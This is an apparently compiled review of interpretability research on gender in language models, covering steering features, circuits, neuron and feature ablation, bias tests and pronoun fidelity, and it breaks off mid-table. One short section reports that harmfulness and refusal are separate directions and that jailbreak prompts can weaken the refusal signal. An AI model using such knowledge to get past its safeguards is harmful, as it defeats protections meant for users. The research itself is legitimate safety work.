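One early feature responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82. Boosting it slightly had no effect, and boosting it a lot made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A late feature for "hair" has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Boosting it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Choosing features by their output scores made steering two to three times as effective as in an earlier benchmark.

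For gender, this suggests that the feature that responds to "sister" and the one that promotes "she" may be different units in different layers, which matters when ablating features to reduce bias. But a low output score doesn't prove that a feature is unused. The "primary" feature did affect the output, through later layers that supplied "school". An early feature that responds to women's names could likewise lower a hiring score without making the word "she" more likely.

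### Recognising harm and refusing

Encoding and action are also separate in how chatbots handle dangerous requests, which developers train them to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that models represent "this is harmful" and "I should refuse" as different directions.

To tell the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, the researchers added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. Pushing along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No", although the same push makes the model turn down ordinary requests. One reader objected that "No" is a word of refusal, so this direction may represent refusing words more than a decision to decline. The researchers accepted that it might be shallow in this way, but the two directions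 have different effects either way. Some prompts that trick a model into complying weaken the refusal signal but leave the representation of the request as harmful largely intact.

### Another prompt or further training

One objection is that an unused encoding may not stay unused, and the amnesic probing experiments provide evidence for this. When the words were visible, BERT didn't need phrase boundaries. In a second experiment, Elazar and colleagues hid each word, so that BERT had to infer it from the context. Removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while random removals lowered it only to 57.3%. The effect is small, but a property that was irrelevant to the first task was slightly useful for the second.

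Further training can also create a new route from a model's encoding of gender to its output. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) tested models that had been trained to reduce gender bias. The researchers froze each language model and retrained only the classification layer on top of it, using biased data. The bias came back in every model, and how easily a probe could extract gender from the representations predicted how much came back.

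Probe results can indicate how easily later training could make a model act on gender, though they are weak evidence of whether it does so now. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on its own past hiring decisions, which favoured men. If gender is easy to read from the model's representations, a small change to the last layer could be enough to reproduce that preference. The company would have to test the model again after every round of training, on each kind of prompt it plans to use.

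## Do facts and stereotypes about gender run through the same components?

If the neurons that make a model favour "she" for a nurse also help it choose "she" for a queen, switching them off to remove the stereotype will also impair the correct choice. Researchers in two recent experiments reached opposite conclusions about this problem. Veloso and Schütze found that facts and stereotypes share so many components that switching neurons off is an unreliable way to remove bias. Shan and Mueller found that they could weaken stereotypes about occupations while the model could still tell men's first names from women's.

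### Early searches in GPT-2

Earlier researchers had located components that affect gendered words, but they had not separated facts from stereotypes. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) studied GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI. In one example, the model continued "The nurse said that" with "she" at a probability of 22.4% and "he" at 3.1%. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", "she" fell to 2.4% and "he" rose to 31.5%. They then patched neuron activations from the "man" sentence into the "nurse" sentence and measured how far the pronoun probabilities shifted. Patching a tiny fraction of the neurons, mostly in the word vectors and the first layer, reproduced the effect of patching them all. In a separate experiment on WinoBias sentences, where they changed "she" to "he", ten of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small matched the effect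 of all 144.

Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes both a stereotype and a fact. In the toy model, where x = c + 0.6s, a nurse has c = 0 and s = −1, so x is −0.6. A man has c = 1 and s = 0, so x is 1. Of the change of 1.6, losing the stereotype contributes 0.6 and gaining a stated gender contributes 1.0. A neuron that responds only to the word "man" would therefore look like a source of bias. Vig and colleagues had human ratings of how far each occupation is male or female by definition, as "actress" is, and how far by stereotype, but they added the two ratings together before comparing the sum with the model's behaviour.

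In 2023, Mathwin and colleagues described a preliminary circuit for gendered pronouns in GPT-2 small, and Chintam and colleagues looked for the components responsible for gender bias in an English language model. Veloso and Schütze object that such research either covers a single task, such as predicting pronouns, or fails to distinguish correct gender from stereotyped gender.

### The GKnow prompts

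GKnow covers both facts and stereotypes about gender. Each prompt contains a cue to someone's gender and leaves out a word for the model to predict. Cues and predictions come in the same five kinds: pronouns, words for gender itself (such as "woman" or "male"), first names, nouns with a fixed gender (such as "sister"), and stereotyped words. The stereotyped words are 40 occupations and 62 adjectives, such as "nurturing" and "ambitious". Pairing each kind of cue with every other kind of prediction gives twenty types of prompt, of which eight involve a stereotyped word and twelve are factual.

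When the model has to produce a name, a noun or an occupation, any particular expected word has a probability well below 1%, so Veloso and Schütze concentrated on the eight types in which it predicts a pronoun or a gender:

| Cue | Predicting a pronoun | Predicting a gender |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | – | She identifies as [female] |
| Word for gender | The woman is nice, isn't [she] | – |
| First name | Mary is nice, isn't [she] | Mary identifies as [female] |
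| Noun with fixed gender | The sister is nice, isn't [she] | The sister identifies as [female] |
| Stereotyped word | The nurse is nice, isn't [she] | The nurse identifies as [female] |

The last row is stereotyped and the others are factual. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, from Meta, and Olmo-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI.

### Finding and comparing circuits

For each type of prompt, Veloso and Schütze looked for a circuit made of edges. An edge connects an earlier component u to a later component v, which reads the running sum and therefore receives whatever u has written. Scoring an edge takes a second version of each prompt, with a cue of the opposite gender:

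score(u → v) = (z′ − z) · average gradient at v

Here z is u's output on the original prompt and z′ is its output on the altered one, so the bracket measures how much u's output changes between them. The gradient measures how much a small change in v's input affects the error in the model's answer. The method averages this gradient over five steps between the two prompts, because the gradient at a single point can be misleading.

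Next, they built a circuit by adding the highest-scoring edges, 10,000 at a time, until it recovered at least 80% of the model's performance with every other edge ablated. The share of performance that a circuit recovers is its *faithfulness*. A circuit of 10,000 edges contains less than 1% of the edges in either model.

The overlap between two circuits is the number of edges in both divided by the number in either. *Cross-task faithfulness* is how well the circuit for one task performs on another. Both were high between stereotyped and factual prompts. In Llama, the circuit for guessing the gender of a nurse or a "nurturing person" had a faithfulness of 1.0 on factual prompts such as "She identifies as", which means it recovered the model's full performance. The circuit found for that factual task had a lower faithfulness on the same prompts.

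This is evidence of shared components, but some sharing is expected because a circuit has to contain everything needed for the answer, including the parts that process the question and the parts that output "female". Even if c and s entered x by separate routes in the toy model, they would share everything after x. The type of answer made some difference, as circuits for predicting gender recovered an average of 77.2% of performance across the gender prompts and 72.9% across the pronoun prompts.

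The altered prompts may also have increased the overlap between the two circuits. For a stereotyped prompt about a nurse, Veloso and Schütze replaced "nurse" with a word that means a man, much as Vig and colleagues did. Edges that respond to words with gender in their definition therefore score highly in the search for a stereotype circuit. Replacing "nurse" with "carpenter" would have compared one stereotype with another.

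The usual procedure averages each edge's score over all the prompts in a set. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that this also assumes the model uses the same computation for every prompt. If Llama handles "nurse" differently from "nurturing person", a single circuit for both will hide the difference.

### Does a task have only one circuit?

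Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that a task can have more than one circuit in GPT-2 small, which makes it harder to compare two tasks by their circuits. One of their tasks was gender agreement, in which the model has to continue "Margaret is describing" with "herself" instead of "himself". They searched for a small circuit that could do the task with the rest of the network switched off, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing the same edges.

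The two circuits got 96.0% and 95.3% of the sentences right, but their edges overlapped by only 6.2%. Their components overlapped by 62.1%, so the circuits differ mainly in how they connect the same heads and layers. Without the penalty, changing only the random starting point of the search reduced the edge overlap to 21.0%. Twenty searches with the penalty produced circuits that used 5,791 different edges in total, only 15 of which appeared in all twenty.

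The network depended on these circuits. When Chen and colleagues removed one and ran the rest of the network, it got 43% of the gender sentences right on average, slightly worse than guessing. Their mathematical explanation for why different circuits can do the same task is that there are an enormous number of ways to choose a small set of edges. If the edges' contributions roughly add up, some very different sets must produce almost the same output.

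Two circuits for the same task can have almost no edges in common, so a low overlap between a stereotype circuit and a factual one would be poor evidence that the model processes stereotypes and facts separately. The high overlap in GKnow is harder to dismiss, but it describes only the circuits that one search method found. Llama may also contain a circuit for the nurse prompts that shares few edges with the one for "she". Cross-task faithfulness is less affected by this problem because it measures what a circuit can do, regardless of which edges it contains.

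Chen and colleagues also found that an earlier version of GKnow's scoring method selected different edges when they changed the names in their prompts. The names should not have mattered, because the task was to work out which of two people had received something.

Redundancy also affects ablation. In that task about two people, three edges alone were enough for 86.7% accuracy. Removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, while removing any two cut it to about 31%. A researcher who tested the edges one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered.

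### Switching off neurons

Veloso and Schütze ablated neurons in groups. They ranked the neurons in the feed-forward layers by how much each one raised the probability of the expected answer as its value went from zero to normal in 20 steps. They used only stereotyped gender prompts for the ranking, since a developer trying to remove bias would start with those. They then set the top 10 or 50 neurons to zero and tested the model on new prompts. This procedure doesn't need an altered prompt, so it avoids the mixture of "nurse" and "man".

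The table shows the effect of switching off 50 neurons in Llama. The percentages are shares of the probability that the model gives to three candidates, such as "she", "he" and "they".

| Prompts | Expected gender | Opposite gender | Neutral word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped, before | 67.7% | 28.9% | 3.4% |
| Stereotyped, after | 47.0% | 23.8% | 29.2% |
| Factual, before | 91.5% | 7.2% | 1.3% |
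| Factual, after | 79.9% | 12.4% | 7.8% |

The stereotyped answer lost 20.6 points, but the factual answer also lost 11.6. Before the ablation, Llama favoured the right gender on every factual prompt. Afterwards it favoured the opposite gender on 5.5% of them and a neutral word on another 5%.

The ablation's damage to factual prompts looks worse if one compares only the two genders. On stereotyped prompts, the expected gender was 2.3 times as probable as the opposite one before the ablation and 2.0 times afterwards, so the preference for the stereotype hardly changed. On factual prompts, the ratio fell from about 13 to about 6. In the nurse example, the ablation mostly made "they" or "person" more likely. That is an improvement when nobody knows the nurse's gender, but it leaves the association between nurses and women largely in place.

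Switching off 50 random neurons had almost no effect, so the damage did not come from the number of neurons switched off. The most informative control switched off 50 neurons that ranked highly for stereotyped gender prompts but not for factual ones. This moved the stereotyped answer only from 67.7% to 68.0%, so the neurons that mattered for the stereotype were the ones that also mattered for facts.

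Some of the shared neurons have an obvious function. One late neuron in Olmo pushes the output towards "she" and "her" and away from "he" and "his", and it ranked highly for prompts about sisters, women's names and stereotyped occupations. Such a neuron could help produce the word "she" whether the model is drawing on a fact or a stereotype.

The damage from an ablation also depends on the value that replaces the neuron's own. When Veloso and Schütze set the 50 neurons in Llama to their average values instead of zero, the stereotyped answer fell by only 6.1 points and the factual one by 3.3. In Olmo, the same procedure lowered the stereotyped answer by 13.9 points and the factual one by 32.5. Olmo also became less likely to produce a pronoun at all. Switching off its top five neurons reduced the number of personal pronouns among its ten most likely next words from 308 to 130, counted over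 all the stereotyped pronoun prompts, and verbs took many of their places.

### The loss that a bias test misses

A developer who tested only prompts about nurses and carpenters would see the stereotyped answer fall from 67.7% to 47.0% and count the repair as a success. They would miss the factual loss, which shows up only with prompts about sisters and queens. WinoBias also lacks such prompts, as does StereoSet, a bias test that offers a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an unrelated way to complete each sentence. The 50-neuron ablation lowered the share of stereotyped completions in StereoSet by 2.7 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance but would still register as an improvement on this kind of test.

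Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar (2023), in *DiFair*, built a test to expose this trade-off. It has 2,506 sentences from Wikipedia and Reddit, each with one gendered word hidden. In 984 of them the rest of the sentence indicates the gender of the hidden word, and in 1,522 it does not. Let d be the average difference between the probabilities of the likeliest masculine word and the likeliest feminine word. The scores are:

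specific score = d, on sentences that indicate a gender

neutral score = 1 − d, on sentences that do not

combined score = 2 × specific × neutral / (specific + neutral)

A model that always rates both genders equally gets a perfect neutral score but a combined score of zero. A person who did the task scored 93.9 out of 100. The table shows what several methods of reducing bias did to BERT, the model from the amnesic probing experiments:

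| Method | Specific | Neutral | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0 | 63.9 | 60.8 |
| Further training on text with genders swapped | 34.1 | 86.4 | 48.9 |
| Training with more units randomly switched off | 55.2 | 68.6 | 61.2 |
| Auto-Debias, which trains the model to equalise its predictions for the two genders | 13.9 | 91.8 | 24.2 |

Auto-Debias had by far the best neutral score but the worst combined score. This trade-off isn't inevitable, since randomly switching off more units slightly improved the combined score. In a larger version of BERT, however, the same method cut the specific score from 64.8 to 19.7.

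DiFair's specific score depends on the size of the difference between the genders, not its direction, so a model that confidently called every queen "he" would do well on it. GKnow avoids this problem by specifying the expected word.

Veloso and Schütze ran Llama on the 112 DiFair sentences in which the hidden word comes last. Switching off ten neurons reduced the difference between the genders from 45.6 to 40.3 points on sentences that indicate a gender. On neutral sentences, the difference fell from 6.5 to 5.8 points, which could be chance. By this measure, switching off the neurons made the model worse at using facts about gender without clearly reducing its bias.

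### Switching off sparse features

Shan and Mueller worked with sparse autoencoder features in an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B. They gave the model lists of eight names or occupations and told it to write a label after each one. In two tasks, it labeled the gender or race of people with certain first names. In two more, it assigned a gender or race to each of 41 occupations, where any consistent answer is a stereotype. In the fifth, it chose the level of education an occupation requires.

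They selected features in two main ways. *Attribution* estimates each feature's indirect effect on the model's answer. *Correlation* measures how regularly the feature is active when a particular label, such as "female", applies. For each method they ablated the top 100 features per layer, at the end of the name or occupation. They measured bias as:

bias = Σ P(label) × log( P(label) / R(label) )

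P is how often the model assigns each label to an occupation, and R is the distribution that counts as fair. For gender, R is half and half. For race, it is a quarter for each of four groups, and for education it comes from American labour statistics. The bias is zero when P and R are the same. The table gives the results for features selected on the name tasks.

| Features removed | Accuracy on names | Bias on occupations | Change in bias |
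|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, by attribution | 87.3% → 88.0% | 0.686 → 0.644 | −6.1% |
| Gender, by correlation | 87.3% → 87.5% | 0.686 → 0.656 | −4.4% |
| Race, by attribution | 94.9% → 92.9% | 0.910 → 0.599 | −34.2% |
| Race, by correlation | 94.9% → 95.2% | 0.910 → 1.125 | +23.6% |

In relative terms, accuracy on names rose by 0.8% after the attribution-based gender ablation and fell by 2.1% after the race ablation. Shan and Mueller conclude that the mechanisms behind stereotypes are independent of those that recognise demographic groups.

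Three of the 41 occupations account for nearly all of the average reduction in gender bias. Bias fell by 0.59 for cooks and by 0.54 each for CEOs and supervisors. It did not change at all for most occupations. The race ablation affected more occupations, but bias rose for some of them, including janitors and carpenters, while it fell sharply for sheriffs and engineers.

A method that reduces bias for one attribute can increase it for another. For education, removing the features selected by attribution raised the bias by 75.5%, because the model began to answer "Bachelor" for almost everything. Before the ablation, the model mostly assigned counsellors a master's degree. Afterwards, 86% of its answers for them were a bachelor's degree and the rest were high school. Removing features selected by correlation lowered the bias by 30.7%.

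It is also unclear what the ablated features represent. The examples Shan and Mueller describe, from the gender and race tasks, respond to dates and numbers, scientific terms and programming syntax. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model treats formal language as a sign of competence and associates competence with particular groups. But their prompts are rigidly formatted lists, so features for code and technical text might instead help the model follow the format. When they reversed the format and asked for the label before the word, the gender ablations reduced bias but also lowered accuracy on names, and the race ablations mostly increased bias as well as lowering accuracy. This would make sense if many of the features were specific to the original prompt format.

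They also tested ordinary sentences from the Winogender schemas, using features selected on the task that pairs gender with occupations. Accuracy rose from 78.5% to 81.4% overall, and from 69.6% to 79.6% on the 240 sentences in which the pronoun doesn't match the occupation's majority gender. Those figures imply that accuracy fell slightly on the other 480 sentences, from 83.0% to 82.3%. One would expect this if gender had less influence on the answer, since a stereotype helps in some sentences and misleads in others.

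However, the method used to select features made little difference, as all four methods improved accuracy on the 240 difficult sentences by 8.7 to 10.0 points. A control with random features would help show whether the choice of features mattered. Winogender does not test whether the model retains its knowledge of gender. Removing these features also made the model's answers on the labelling tasks less fluent. Their perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts a text, rose by 70.5%.

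### Why the two experiments disagree

The disagreement depends partly on what counts as a fact. Shan and Mueller tested factual gender only through first names. GKnow also tests words such as "sister" and pronouns that state a gender. Names were the least typical of these, since the circuits for prompts with names recovered the least performance on other tasks. Gemma could therefore still recognise Mary as a woman's name after an ablation that weakened the link between "sister" and "she".

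Probability is also a more sensitive measure than accuracy, which changes only when the model switches to another answer. After Veloso and Schütze switched off ten neurons in Llama, the probability of the expected answer on factual prompts fell from 91.5% to 90.1%. The model's preferred answer changed on only 1.1% of those prompts, so a test of accuracy alone could easily have missed the drop.

The two ablations also intervene at different points. Veloso and Schütze selected neurons by their effect on the final answer, and the shared neurons they give as examples are all in the last third of the layers. In the toy model, switching these off resembles ablating x, where fact and stereotype have already merged. Shan and Mueller changed the representation of the name or occupation before the model began to write its label, and they used sparse features, which are meant to separate properties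 that a single neuron mixes. Their intervention may be closer to ablating s. If so, both results could be right, because fact and stereotype would have separate inputs that lead to a shared output.

The evidence for separate inputs is weaker than the evidence for a shared output. The gender features in the table were supposed to be the ones with the most influence on how Gemma labels names, yet removing them left its accuracy on names intact. Other features may carry the same information, or the removed ones may have mattered more for the format than for gender, so the intact accuracy doesn't show that the model recognises gender by a different mechanism from the one behind its stereotypes. Results from the smaller Gemma-2-2B give Shan and Mueller some support, since the same method reduced its gender bias by about 24% with no loss of accuracy on names.

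The two experiments also have no model in common. Shan and Mueller could not repeat theirs on Llama because the available sparse autoencoders gave attribution scores that were zero or too low to use. It should be possible, though, to run Gemma on GKnow's factual prompts with Shan and Mueller's gender features ablated. If the probability of "she" after "The sister is nice, isn't" held steady while it fell for the nurse prompt, the ablation would have separated the stereotype from the fact.

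## What decides between a stated pronoun and a stereotyped one?

People in the eye-tracking study stopped relying on a stereotype once the text stated the gender. Many language models also keep to a stated pronoun when the text mentions only one person. When the text mentions a second person, the models make far more mistakes, and most of these don't come from the stereotype.

### Keeping to a stated pronoun

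Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, introduced a task they call *pronoun fidelity*, in which a model has to keep using the pronoun that a text has given someone. An item about a technician might read:

- The technician was hungry because she had skipped lunch.
- The customer was tired because they had slept badly.
- The technician said that ___ had finished the repair.

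The answer is "she". The second sentence is a distractor, which is about someone else with a different pronoun. An item can have zero to five distractors. RUFF is a dataset of over 5 million items built from templates like these, covering sixty occupations and the pronouns "he", "she", "they" and "xe". Two people each got 99.8% of a sample of 600 items right.

Gautam and colleagues tested 37 versions of models with up to 70 billion parameters. Without distractors, most did well, though they did better with "he" than with "she", and worse still with "they" or "xe". A single distractor lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points on average. With five distractors, Llama-2-70B got 37% right, while guessing would get 25%. A program that repeated the first pronoun in the text would have scored 100%, because RUFF always introduces the right person first.

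Those models date from 2023 or earlier. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley and colleagues gave ten open models from 2024 and 2025 a multiple-choice version of the task that left out the pronoun "xe". One distractor still lowered the accuracy of all ten, by 8 to 42 points. The table shows the largest model from each family.

| Model | No distractor | One distractor | One distractor, stated pronoun "she" |
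|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 90.4% | 48.8% | 33.3% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 85.4% | 51.6% | 45.8% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 94.2% | 74.2% | 86.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.2% | 82.0% | 84.5% |

With a distractor, Llama-3.1-70B chose the wrong pronoun for two thirds of the people whom the text had called "she".

### Someone else's pronoun

A model that answers "they" in the example has repeated the customer's pronoun, while one that answers "he" may have fallen back on its default for technicians. Gautam and colleagues measured this default by giving the model only the last sentence. They excluded cases where the default matched the customer's pronoun. Of the remaining errors, 74–93% were one of these two kinds.

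Repeating the distractor's pronoun was the main error in models that process text only from left to right, as nearly all current ones do. Its share of errors grew with the number of distractors, to just under 85%. Larger models generally repeated the distractor's pronoun more and fell back on their default pronoun less. So if a model calls the technician "he" after a sentence about a male customer, it may be repeating the customer's pronoun rather than applying a stereotype.

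The same thing happens when the text doesn't state the technician's gender. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* describes an experiment in which one sentence gives the customer a pronoun and the next has a blank for the mechanic's. When the models saw only the second sentence, the choices of four of the five correlated with people's ratings of how feminine each role is. Adding the first sentence removed the correlation in almost every case, and the customer's pronoun then predicted the mechanic's better than the stereotype did in all five models. In 19–52% of sentence pairs, depending on the model, a fixed tendency to repeat the customer's pronoun couldn't fully explain the effect.

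A stereotype that looks strong in a single sentence may therefore matter much less in a longer text. However, guessing the mechanic's gender from a stranger's is no better than guessing it from a stereotype.

### Three candidate mechanisms

Trinley and colleagues looked inside the models for three mechanisms:

- *Binding* connects the technician with her stated pronoun and retrieves it later.
- *Repetition* reuses the most recent pronoun, whoever it refers to.
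- *Stereotype* supplies the model's default pronoun for the occupation.

In the example these give "she", "they" and "he". To find out which part of a representation carries which mechanism, the researchers paired each text, the *base*, with a second text, the *source*, and copied part of the model's internal state from the source into the base. They built three datasets of 14,400 pairs. In each, two mechanisms predict the same pronoun for the source and the third predicts another. For a technician whose default is "he", the predictions are:

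| Mechanism singled out | Binding | Repetition | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype | she | she | he |
| Repetition | he | she | he |
| Binding | she | he | he |

Suppose the base text calls the technician "they", and a swap on the first dataset changes the answer to "he". The swap can't have carried over the source's stated pronoun or its latest one, because both are "she".

### Swapping part of a representation

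Ordinary activation patching could replace the whole vector at some layer, which would carry over everything the source contains. *Distributed alignment search* looks for a smaller part to swap. It first rotates the vectors, which means describing them along new axes, because a concept rarely lines up with the original numbers. With h(base) and h(source) for the vectors from the two runs, the swap is:

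new h = R⁻¹ [ (1 − m) · R h(base) + m · R h(source) ]

R is the rotation and R⁻¹ undoes it. The list m has a 1 for each rotated coordinate to take from the source and a 0 for each one to keep. The dot here means multiplying two lists number by number. Researchers call this swap an *interchange intervention*, and the swapped coordinates form a *subspace*.

Suppose each vector has two numbers, and the pronoun depends on their difference while their sum encodes something else. The base is (3, 1), with a sum of 4 and a difference of 2. The source is (2, 6), with a sum of 8 and a difference of −4. Keeping the base's sum and taking the source's difference gives (0, 4). Copying either number from the source into the base would have changed the sum as well.

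The search adjusts R and m to make the model's answers after the swap match what one mechanism predicts. Its score is the share of matches on held-out pairs. In six models of 1 to 13 billion parameters, the best scores for each mechanism ranged from 0.60 to 1.00, so all three can change the pronoun. But the search selects whatever subspace changes the answer as desired, so a high score doesn't prove that the model relies on that subspace when nobody intervenes.

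It also does not prove that the three subspaces are different. Trinley and colleagues therefore tested each trained subspace on all three datasets without further training. On the dataset that singles out repetition, the repetition subspace scored highest in every model (0.68 to 0.99), while the other two scored between 0.14 and 0.63. On the dataset that singles out the stereotype, the binding and stereotype subspaces both scored higher than the repetition subspace, and their scores were within 0.13 of each other in five of the six models.

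Repetition is therefore distinct from binding and stereotype, which overlap. The evidence that binding is a separate mechanism is weak, because the binding subspace didn't rank first in any model on the dataset meant to isolate it. In RUFF, binding also predicts the same pronoun as repeating the first one, because the first pronoun is always correct.

OLMo-2-1B defaulted to "he" for all sixty occupations, including nurse and receptionist, so what the experiment calls a stereotype in that model is a general preference for "he".

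### How the three combine

No single mechanism matched the models' behaviour, so Trinley and colleagues combined them. Each mechanism adds a weight to the score of the pronoun it predicts, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the weights are 1 for binding, 2 for repetition and 1 for the stereotype, "she" gets 21% in the example, "they" 58% and "he" 21%. If the customer is "he" instead of "they", the repetition and stereotype weights both go to "he", which rises to 84%, while the correct "she" drops to 11%.

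With fitted weights, the combination's probabilities matched those of the ten models with a similarity of 0.915 to 0.995, where 1 is a perfect match. Leaving out binding lowered the similarity by at most 0.024 and raised it in two models. Leaving out both repetition and stereotype lowered it more, from 0.915 to 0.700 for Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers conclude that models rely mainly on repetition and stereotype, and that binding contributes little.

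These numbers are less impressive than they look because the scale is lenient. If a model gave the three pronouns 50%, 30% and 20%, a prediction of one third each would score about 0.975. In OLMo-2-32B, each of the three mechanisms scored at least 0.98 on its own. The comparison also puts binding at a disadvantage, because binding has one weight for all pronouns, while repetition and stereotype each have a separate weight for "he", "she" and "they". The researchers also fitted the weights to the models' answers after swaps of whole vectors, not to their answers on ordinary text.

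### Two copying routes

Some attention heads must bring the pronoun to the blank. Feucht and colleagues had earlier found that some heads copy the meaning of a whole word, while others copy exact tokens. Trinley and colleagues expected binding and stereotype to use the first kind, because both retrieve a pronoun that belongs to "technician". They expected repetition to use the second kind.

To find the heads for each route, they ran the same sentences in two different orders, patched each head's output from one run into the other, and measured how much the relevant pronoun gained. They then switched off the highest-scoring heads one after another and measured accuracy on 50 new items for each route:

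| Model | Concept heads switched off | Accuracy | Token heads switched off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 1.00 → 0.96 | 21 | 0.48 → 0.76 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 11 | 0.94 → 0.16 | 72 | 0.80 → 0.44 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11 | 0.80 → 0.16 | 41 | 0.34 → 0.08 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 16 | 0.98 → 0.70 | 61 | 0.68 → 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23 | 0.98 → 0.86 | 49 | 0.80 → 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29 | 0.88 → 0.30 | 1 | 0.46 → 0.90 |

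In most of the models, a few concept heads have a large effect. Switching off the same number of random heads never caused a drop of more than 0.07. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, switching off the concept heads caused no larger a drop than switching off random ones. This model may spread the computation over many more heads.

Token copying usually has no such small group of heads. But switching off the token heads in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B made the models more accurate, which suggests that the two routes compete. In Qwen, a single head accounted for the whole improvement.

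Fact and stereotype might share a route because the model processes text from left to right. Its vector for the first "technician" can't contain the "she" that comes later, but its vector for the second can contain both the stated pronoun and the association with men. A head that copies gender from the second "technician" would copy that mixture, which is x in the toy model.

The head experiment measured only whether models found the stated pronoun. The claim that stereotypes pass through the same heads is based on the overlap between the subspaces. A direct test would switch off the concept heads while the model reads a text that doesn't state the technician's pronoun, and check whether its preference for "he" weakens.

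### Strengthening the context instead

If the route is shared, disabling it would also damage the permitted use of the stated pronoun. Veloso and Schütze had the same problem when they switched off neurons. OLMo-2-1B's fall from 94% to 16% indicates how large the damage could be.

The alternative is to make the stated pronoun count for more. In the toy model, this means giving c a larger weight, for example:

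x = 3c + 0.6s

Strengthening the context lowers the probability of "he" for a technician called "she" from 0.31 to under 0.01. When the text states no gender, the probability stays at 0.77. The stereotype therefore still informs the model's guess when gender is unstated, but has little effect when the text states it, much as in the human readers. However, the hiring score also depends on x, so the gap between a man and a woman with the same skill grows from 1.0 to 3.0 points. Strengthening the context thus addresses the evidence problem but worsens the use problem, unless the developer also blocks the path from gender to the score.

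A model also has to link a stronger cue to the right person. German is a useful test because the article and noun usually show the gender again right before the blank. *GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026), a German version of RUFF, found only weak occupational stereotyping and no significant difference in accuracy between "er" (he) and "sie" (she). Distractors still lowered accuracy sharply, and 72–84% of Llama-3.3-70B's errors repeated the other person's pronoun. The extra cues seem to help more against stereotyping than against repeating the other person's pronoun.

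### Does training in reasoning help?

A model might do better if it first worked out who has which pronoun, but asking it to do so isn't enough. When Gautam and colleagues told FLAN-T5-XXL, a Google model, to think step by step, it did worse than when it answered directly. It often gave an answer immediately instead of reasoning first, and sometimes gave a different one at the end.

Training may work better than prompting. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained six open models on about 800,000 examples written by its reasoning model R1, three quarters of which were mathematics, code and logic. *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models* (Gautam, 2026) compared the resulting models with the originals on six sets of pronoun tasks. Accuracy rose by 31% in relative terms, and all six sets improved. When the text contained one distractor, though,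 most of the reasoning models did only slightly better than choosing at random between the two pronouns in the text.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from reasoning. Five of the six original models had not been trained to follow instructions, and some of their errors were failures to answer the question. The sixth, Llama-3.3-70B, already followed instructions, and its accuracy on RUFF without distractors fell after the reasoning training. When Gautam compared versions of Qwen, ordinary instruction training improved pronoun fidelity more than reasoning training did, but reasoning training did better on coreference, where the model has to say who a pronoun refers to.

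Of 116 answers that became correct, 78% came with plausible reasoning, although a model's written reasoning isn't always what produced its answer. The reasoning also frequently appealed to stereotypes about names and occupations. Reasoning at length can therefore lead a model to bring back a stereotype even when the text has already settled the question.

Rewarding reasoning that relies on relevant material might help more than longer reasoning. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that reasoning models write more and answer less accurately when irrelevant material resembles the question, as a sentence about another person's pronoun would. A training reward called RARE reduced the share of reasoning that followed the irrelevant material and led to higher accuracy than rewarding correct answers alone. The experiments did not involve pronouns.

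### English templates and newer models

The evidence on mechanisms comes from artificial English sentences that contain at most one distractor and cover only three pronouns. Trinley and colleagues left out "xe" because models usually split it into several tokens, so neopronouns may work differently. They ran the full subspace search and the head experiment only on non-reasoning models of up to 13 billion parameters. *ProText* (2026), a newer test of misgendering, uses longer and more natural texts, but most of these concern one person, so they don't test whether a model confuses two people.

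The closest results for more recent models come from logic problems. *QMFOL* (2026) added up to 20 irrelevant rules to each problem, and accuracy fell less for Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.4-High than for most of the other models. So the 34-point loss from 2024 may greatly overstate how easily a current model confuses two people's pronouns. Running RUFF on current models would test this more directly, but the dataset has been public since 2024 and may be in their training data, so a high score could partly reflect memory.

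## What changes in languages where nouns have grammatical gender?

In Spanish, "the new table is broken" is "la mesa nueva está rota". The article, adjective and participle are all feminine because "mesa" (table) is. A model that writes Spanish or Russian therefore needs to use grammatical gender even in sentences about objects.

The unwanted part of gender is also harder to isolate. "Enfermera" (female nurse) takes feminine articles and adjectives, means a woman, and names a job that people associate with women. Only the last is a stereotype, but all three can make the word's vector look feminine.

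### Grammatical gender in word vectors

The first evidence comes from older systems that assigned each word the same vector in every sentence. Training gave words similar vectors if they tended to appear near the same words. In Italian, the masculine noun "viaggio" (journey) occurs with "lungo" (long), while the feminine noun "gita" (trip) occurs with "lunga". In *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?*, Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg (2019) tested whether such differences make nouns' vectors less similar. They measured the similarity of the two vectors in each of 529 pairs of nouns for things, where 1 means that the vectors point the same way. They used the English translations as a control.

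| Vectors | Pairs with the same gender | Pairs with different genders | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.442 | 0.385 | 0.057 |
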